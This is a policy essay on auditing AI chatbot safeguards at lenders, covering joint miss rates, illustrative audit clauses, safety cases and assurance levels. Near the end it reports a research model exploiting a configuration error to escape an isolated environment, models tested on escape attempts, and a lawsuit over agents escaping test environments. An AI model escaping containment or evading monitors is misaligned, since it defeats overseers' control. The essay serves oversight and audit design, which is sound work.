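No test can reveal every weakness a determined attacker will find next year, but the lender can offer evidence about how much an attacker could gain and how quickly its staff would respond. If the chatbot can quote only approved texts, for example, an attacker gains less by tricking it. Records of earlier attacks can show whether staff took hours or months to detect and block them.

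Very rare harms are impractical to measure directly, because showing that fewer than one harmful case in a million gets through would take about three million harmful cases. Measuring the hazard and the safeguards separately sometimes helps. Suppose monitoring shows that at most one conversation in 100,000 produces a certain kind of draft, and a test with 300 constructed examples shows that the joint miss rate is below 1%. Such a draft should then get past the safeguards in at most about one conversation in ten million, if the constructed examples resemble real ones.

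For some harms, including several of the catastrophes that Dung and Mai consider, nobody can construct realistic examples. An assessor then has to examine the design, asking what could defeat each safeguard and giving no extra credit to safeguards that share a weakness. Developers can present this reasoning as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* contains an example safety case for safeguards against misuse.

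Harms to people's rights can be hard to label. Two lawyers may disagree about whether a chatbot discouraged an applicant because of her religion. For one of Yang's collections, a second person labelled 224 actions without seeing the original labels and disagreed on 31. The researchers discarded those 31, which makes the remaining labels more reliable but probably removes some of the hardest cases.

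Wrong labels can also distort a low miss rate. If 15 of B's 300 "unlawful" drafts are lawful and its filters rightly let them through, B's joint miss rate appears to be about 6% instead of 1.4%. Another lawyer should therefore read every joint miss, which is feasible because there are few. To test for discrimination, the auditor can ask pairs of questions that differ only in the customer's name or religion, and can compare outcomes between groups as Colorado and New York do.

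Many sets of safeguards include human reviewers, but tests of those safeguards rarely cover them. A lender can place unlawful drafts in the reviewers' ordinary queue and count how many they stop. If they stop all 60 drafts in a test of 60, their miss rate is below about 5% with 95% confidence. The test drafts should be infrequent and look like the others, because people who expect a problem search harder for it. If the lender can't run this test, it can at least record how often reviewers overrule the filters and how long they spend on each answer, since a reviewer who approves 500 answers in an hour has about seven seconds for each.

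## How could audit requirements be worded to reward risk reduction?

Few lenders will pay for tests like these if a list of filters already satisfies their auditor. A framework can change that by requiring a result. The two requirements in this table are illustrations for the lenders' chatbots, and neither comes from an existing framework:

| A typical presence-based requirement | The same requirement, rewritten |
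|---|---|
| The provider shall implement appropriate safeguards against unlawful credit advice and keep records showing that each one operates. | The provider shall show that no more than 2% of the unlawful drafts its system produces get past all its safeguards together. |

Lender A can meet the first requirement with four settings files and some logs. To meet the second, it has to run all its filters on the same drafts, and it will find that about 5% of them get through.

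### Five illustrative clauses

The rewritten sentence still leaves room for evasion. A lender could define unlawful advice narrowly, test only in English, or rely on a result from before its supplier changed the model. Five further clauses, also illustrations, would make this harder:

1. For each safeguard, the provider shall name the harm it addresses and define what counts as one case of that harm.
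2. For each harm, the provider shall tell the assessor which models, suppliers, data, settings and people more than one safeguard depends on.
3. If several safeguards address the same harm, the assessor shall first credit the one that stops the most cases. Each further safeguard earns credit only for the cases it stops that the safeguards already credited let through.
4. The provider shall report the share of harmful cases that gets past all the safeguards together, the 95% interval for that share, and every test it ran. It shall report attacks by outside testers separately.
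5. The result expires when a model, prompt, rule or setting changes, when the system gains a new language or product, or when an incident reveals a kind of case that the test left out. The provider shall then repeat the test.

Requiring providers to name the harm each control prevents would keep a long register of controls from looking like strong protection. Auditors would no longer count an AI policy, a training course and a chatbot filter as three safeguards against unlawful advice, and they would more easily notice a harm with no safeguard. Some useful controls, such as logs, prevent no harm by themselves. The provider could list a log as supporting the filters that depend on it.

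Companies may object that a list of shared dependencies would show attackers what to target. That is a good reason not to publish the list, but the clause only requires the provider to give it to the assessor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the companies that build the most capable models, similarly suggests giving the full audit report to boards, executives and sometimes regulators, and a summary or redacted version to the public. The list could still leak, but someone who tries a few wordings on Lender A's chatbot may find the shared weakness without it.

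The credit clause changes a lender's incentives the most. On 300 unlawful drafts, Lender A's first filter stops about 270. The second stops about 14 of the remaining 30, the third perhaps one more, and the fourth none. Lender B's second filter stops about 26 of the 30 that its first lets through. Under the clause, A may keep its last two filters, which could be useful if the others crash, but it can't present them as extra protection against unlawful advice.

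### Uncertain results, small firms and gaming

Reporting a joint miss rate with its uncertainty raises more serious difficulties, one of which is legal certainty. If the whole 95% interval has to lie below 2%, a lender that tests 300 drafts passes only if at most one gets through, since two would put the upper end at 2.4%. Lender B would pass about 8% of the time, although its true rate of 1.4% is within the limit. A lender with a true rate of 0.1% would pass about 96% of the time.

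The rule itself can still be clear. "At most one joint miss in 300 cases" is easier to apply than "appropriate safeguards", which could mean almost anything until a court interprets it. But the lender is less able to predict whether it will pass. A regulator can soften this by treating an uncertain result as a reason for a larger test instead of a violation. Chance will still affect the outcome, so companies near the limit have a fair complaint.

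Testing costs are a particular problem for small firms. A credit union with two compliance staff can't collect and label 300 unlawful drafts after every update. But it probably bought its chatbot from a supplier, which could test the standard configuration once for all its customers, under an assessor's supervision. The credit union would then check a smaller set of its own cases. If the filters catch all 60 unlawful drafts in its own languages and products, the joint miss rate for such drafts is below about 5%. The credit union would need a full test only if it changed the filters. For most updates, it could rerun a fixed set of cases automatically.

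Lenders could also game the new number by repeating the test. If Lender B ran the 300-draft test ten times, with fresh drafts each time, and submitted only the best result, its chance of passing would rise from 8% to about 55%. The fourth clause therefore requires the provider to report every test. This would also prevent what happened in New York, where some employers paid for a bias audit and then declined to publish it.

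It is harder to prevent lenders from choosing easy cases. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define the metrics and criteria themselves and protect them against gaming. An auditor who chooses the drafts can stop a lender from leaving out the subtle ones. But the auditor also has to guess how common subtle drafts are in actual use, and that guess can change the joint miss rate severalfold. This is one of the strongest objections to auditing outcomes, because a precise percentage can look more trustworthy than the test set it is based on.

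### The two lenders under the new wording

With the clauses in place, an audit of the two chatbots might produce these results:

| | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| Filters that exist and operate | 4 | 2 |
| Result under the presence-based requirement | Conforms | Conforms |
| Dependencies that all the filters share | Language model, supplier, training data, prompt template, threshold setting, reviewer, lawyer | Reviewer, lawyer |
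| Drafts that the first filter stops, out of 300 | 270 | 270 |
| Further drafts that the other filters stop | 15 | 26 |
| Joint miss rate, with 95% interval | 5.0% (3.1% to 8.1%) | 1.3% (0.5% to 3.4%) |
| Result against a limit of 2% | Does not conform | Not yet shown |

Both lenders conformed before, and A had the longer list. Now A fails and B has more work to do. B might run a larger test, or improve its filters until a small test is enough.

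The credit clause also changes A's best response. Under the presence-based requirement, A could impress an auditor by adding a fifth prompt to the same model, even though it would stop almost nothing new. Under the credit clause, A would do better to replace two of its four filters with a set of fixed rules like B's. If the rules' failures overlapped with the model's as little as they do at B, A's joint miss rate would fall to about 1%, even with one fewer filter.

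### Where the wording could enter each framework

In the EU, wording that rewards risk reduction could go in several parts of the draft risk management standard, prEN 18228. CEN-CENELEC's contents list includes separate processes for setting criteria for each residual risk and for the overall residual risk, and a clause on the test plan. Adding one sentence to the clause on verifying risk control measures would help a lot: "Where several measures address the same hazard, verification shall include a test of those measures together." The draft's definition of foreseeable misuse already includes intentional misuse, which supports testing against customers who try to trick the chatbot.

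CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to speed up their AI standards by skipping the final vote when the public enquiry is positive, in which case they will address comments from the enquiry only in the next version. If they do this with prEN 18228, a suggestion for joint testing might have to wait for the second edition. The European Commission could act sooner by explaining in its planned guidelines on the high-risk requirements that a provider can't judge residual risk from separate miss rates. The guidelines wouldn't bind courts, but a careful lender could cite them.

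ISO/IEC 42001 would need the least official action to reward risk reduction, because a lender could add two columns to its own Statement of Applicability. One would list the components that each control shares with others, and the other would list the cases that only that control stopped. Certified companies have little reason to volunteer this information, since a certifier could then hold them to what they wrote. Large customers could give them a reason by asking for the columns in their contracts.

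NIST could change its voluntary guidance in two ways. It could add suggested actions to a profile: disclosing dependencies under Map 4.2, testing each safeguard's added effect under Measure 1.2, and reporting the joint miss rate under Measure 2.6. It could also pair the input and output filters in its unfinished overlay for generative AI with SC-29, the control on diverse technologies.

American bank regulators have a larger gap in their guidance. In April 2026, the OCC withdrew the 2011 guidance, its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models, and its examiners' handbook on model risk management. The agencies' promised request for information on generative AI would be a good occasion to propose the clauses. In the meantime, a question about shared models would fit in the testing and independent challenge components of the OCC's examiner framework. State examiners could add the same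 question to the list that Pape describes. Neither change would bind banks, but they will usually answer an examiner who asks which filters use the same model.

Insurance commissioners could add two fields to Exhibit C, the section of their evaluation tool on high-risk models: "other safeguards that depend on this model" and "joint miss rate, number of cases and date of test". According to Coverager, the pilot's company surveys were due to run until the end of September, with a 30-day comment period on version 5.0 to begin that month. States don't have to wait for another version, because regulators can tailor the tool's templates and request quantitative information, as the law firm Eversheds Sutherland notes (reproduced by InsuranceNewsNet).

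### Safety cases

Clauses and form fields produce separate pieces of evidence. Engineers often connect these in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) cites a standard definition that calls for a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case", supported by evidence. Companies already write safety cases for high-rise buildings, healthcare and cars that use machine learning.

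Lender B's safety case might begin with the claim that, in ordinary use, at most 3.4% of unlawful drafts reach customers. This depends on several smaller claims: the 300 test drafts resemble real ones, the lawyers labelled them correctly, the tested filters are the ones now running, and the two filters don't share a legal mistake. B must support each claim with evidence, such as the test results, a second lawyer's labels and the supplier's version records. An assessor can then challenge the weakest claim, which is probably that the filters don't share a legal mistake, since the same lawyer advised on both.

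To get credit for four layers under this format, Lender A would have to state in writing that they fail separately, and its own list of dependencies would contradict that claim. A company that only has to keep a register of controls never has to make the claim openly.

The five clauses fit into a safety case with little change. The harm and the joint miss rate make up the main claim, the dependencies are reasons to doubt it, and the credit clause sets out what the lender may conclude from having several filters. The fifth clause states when the argument expires.

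Safety cases suit AI less well than they suit reactors. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that traditional safety cases rely on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known failure modes, which generative AI lacks. The paper proposes reusable templates that match types of claims and arguments to types of evidence, from field data to expert judgement. Retesting after each change deals with unstable designs, but no template can list undiscovered failure modes. Companies also write their own safety cases, so a well-written argument may hide weak evidence unless the assessor looks for counterexamples.

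OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", is still working on a framework for them, and accepts that they may not become as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Safety cases could later support the company's existing reviews. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, covers safeguards from training to deployment. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, models and their safeguards now have to pass a safety review before moving from research to employee use, and another before public release.

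The same article gives an example of evidence of added effect. In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access from an isolated environment, and OpenAI's monitors detected it. The monitors caught at least one case that the isolation let through. A single incident isn't enough to estimate how often both layers would fail together, but OpenAI also has teams of its models try to escape. OpenAI could estimate that rate if it recorded which layer stopped each attempt.

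Outsiders have reason to want such figures. EconoTimes also reports that California sued OpenAI in November over at least 80 incidents in which the state says AI agents escaped testing environments. The state wants a court order requiring safeguards, but an order that only lists them would not show whether they work together.

### Graded levels of assurance

A safety case can be excellent or hopeless, and a reader who isn't an engineer may not see the difference. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that tell readers how much confidence to place in an audit of a frontier developer. Their cost estimates are very uncertain:

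| Level | Length and access | Examples of what auditors can do | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, mostly through an interface to several versions of a system | Switch input and output filters on and off | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with internal documents and staff interviews | Remove and examine all safeguards, and repeat some of the company's tests | $1 million or more |
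| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access to all models | Monitor changes continuously and examine any decision | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with several audit teams | Detect deliberate deception, such as a hidden system without safeguards | Several million dollars a year |

"Frontier AI Auditing" recommends AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) as a minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. According to the paper, the two highest levels were not feasible in January 2026.

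An AAL describes how far to trust the auditor's conclusion, whatever that conclusion is about, so it measures something different from the five levels of evidence. An AAL-4 audit could establish almost beyond doubt that Lender A has four working filters, but this would still be level 3 evidence. A requirement therefore has to specify both what the auditor should measure and how certain the answer should be.

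Several parts of the proposal do support joint testing. Brundage and colleagues warn against "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one part correctly but draws the wrong conclusion about the whole, for example when safe components become unsafe in combination. Even at AAL-1, auditors could compare results with and without filters, and at AAL-2 they could run the removal tests that reveal overlap. Findings would state their conditions explicitly and lapse when those conditions no longer hold, much as under the fifth clause. If a company refused access without a good reason, auditors would draw adverse inferences, as financial auditors do. The credit clause applies the same principle to a lender that doesn't test its second filter.

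At AAL-4, the proposal also calls for several audit teams "with no shared dependencies". Two firms that buy the same test questions could miss the same weakness, so the second audit would add as little as Lender A's fourth filter.

### Who would do the audits

There may not be enough competent auditors to carry out these audits. A joint test of a lender's filters is manageable because a lawyer can label the drafts and an ordinary auditor can count the rows in which every filter failed. Attacking the complete chatbot takes people who know how language models fail, and frontier developers compete to hire them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Staff from three of them contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*. In such a small field, the people who write the standards will often also carry out the audits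 and profit from them.

New laws will increase demand for auditors. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that California passed two laws on AI auditors in September, and that Illinois now requires annual independent audits of major frontier developers. California's registry of auditors doesn't have to open until January 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Brundage and colleagues suggest an accreditation programme and teams that combine specialists from several firms. Both steps are sensible but take years, so the shortage of skilled auditors remains a strong objection to requiring joint evidence everywhere soon.

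Xinhua reports that California defines a "covered AI audit" as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. If that law requires a company only to have a safeguard, even a registered and fully independent auditor can confirm that it exists without testing whether it reduces risk. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed the laws because they could add to regulatory fragmentation. Joint testing might reduce that burden a little, since several regulators could use the same results even if they set different limits.

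Auditors also have a financial reason to be lenient, because one who fails Lender A may lose it as a customer. Brundage and colleagues would limit this through disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and developers. They also want a public body to audit the auditors. But their proposal requires payment from someone other than the audited company only at AAL-3 and above, and AAL-3 isn't yet feasible, so most auditors would still depend on the companies they judge for now. Reporting a joint miss rate helps somewhat, because another auditor can repeat the count and expose a false figure more easily than a false verdict of "appropriate".

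### A short list plus joint evidence

A framework that measured only outcomes could lead companies to neglect basic controls. A lender might tune its filters to pass the test and forget to restrict who can read customers' files. It would also place the same burden on a bank and a bakery. A mixed rule would avoid both problems. Every organisation that uses AI would first have to show a few basics:

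- a named person responsible for each AI system
- access limits on the data it can retrieve
- a log of what it did
- a tested way to switch it off
- at least one working safeguard for each serious harm.

Auditors can check this list quickly, and a small firm can satisfy it without a statistician. Only systems that could cause severe harm would also need joint evidence under the five clauses.

The rule should base severity on the harm a system could do before any safeguards act, as the insurance commissioners' inventory of models does. One measure is the number of harmful cases a year multiplied by the average damage. If the lenders' 1,000 unlawful drafts would each cost a customer $2,000, the total is $2 million. A bakery's chatbot that gives the wrong opening hours 1,000 times, at $5 each, causes $5,000 of harm and needs only the list. An average would miss rare disasters, so any system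 that could kill someone should need joint evidence, however rarely that might happen. The regulator should set these thresholds, because companies that define "high risk" for themselves have a reason to define it narrowly.

The mixed rule addresses the concern about basic controls and much of the concern about cost. However, it also requires joint evidence where it is often hardest to get, because severe harms may be too rare to count or may depend on a kind of attacker not yet encountered. For those harms, the assessor has to rely on the disclosed dependencies and give no credit for a second safeguard that shares them with the first.
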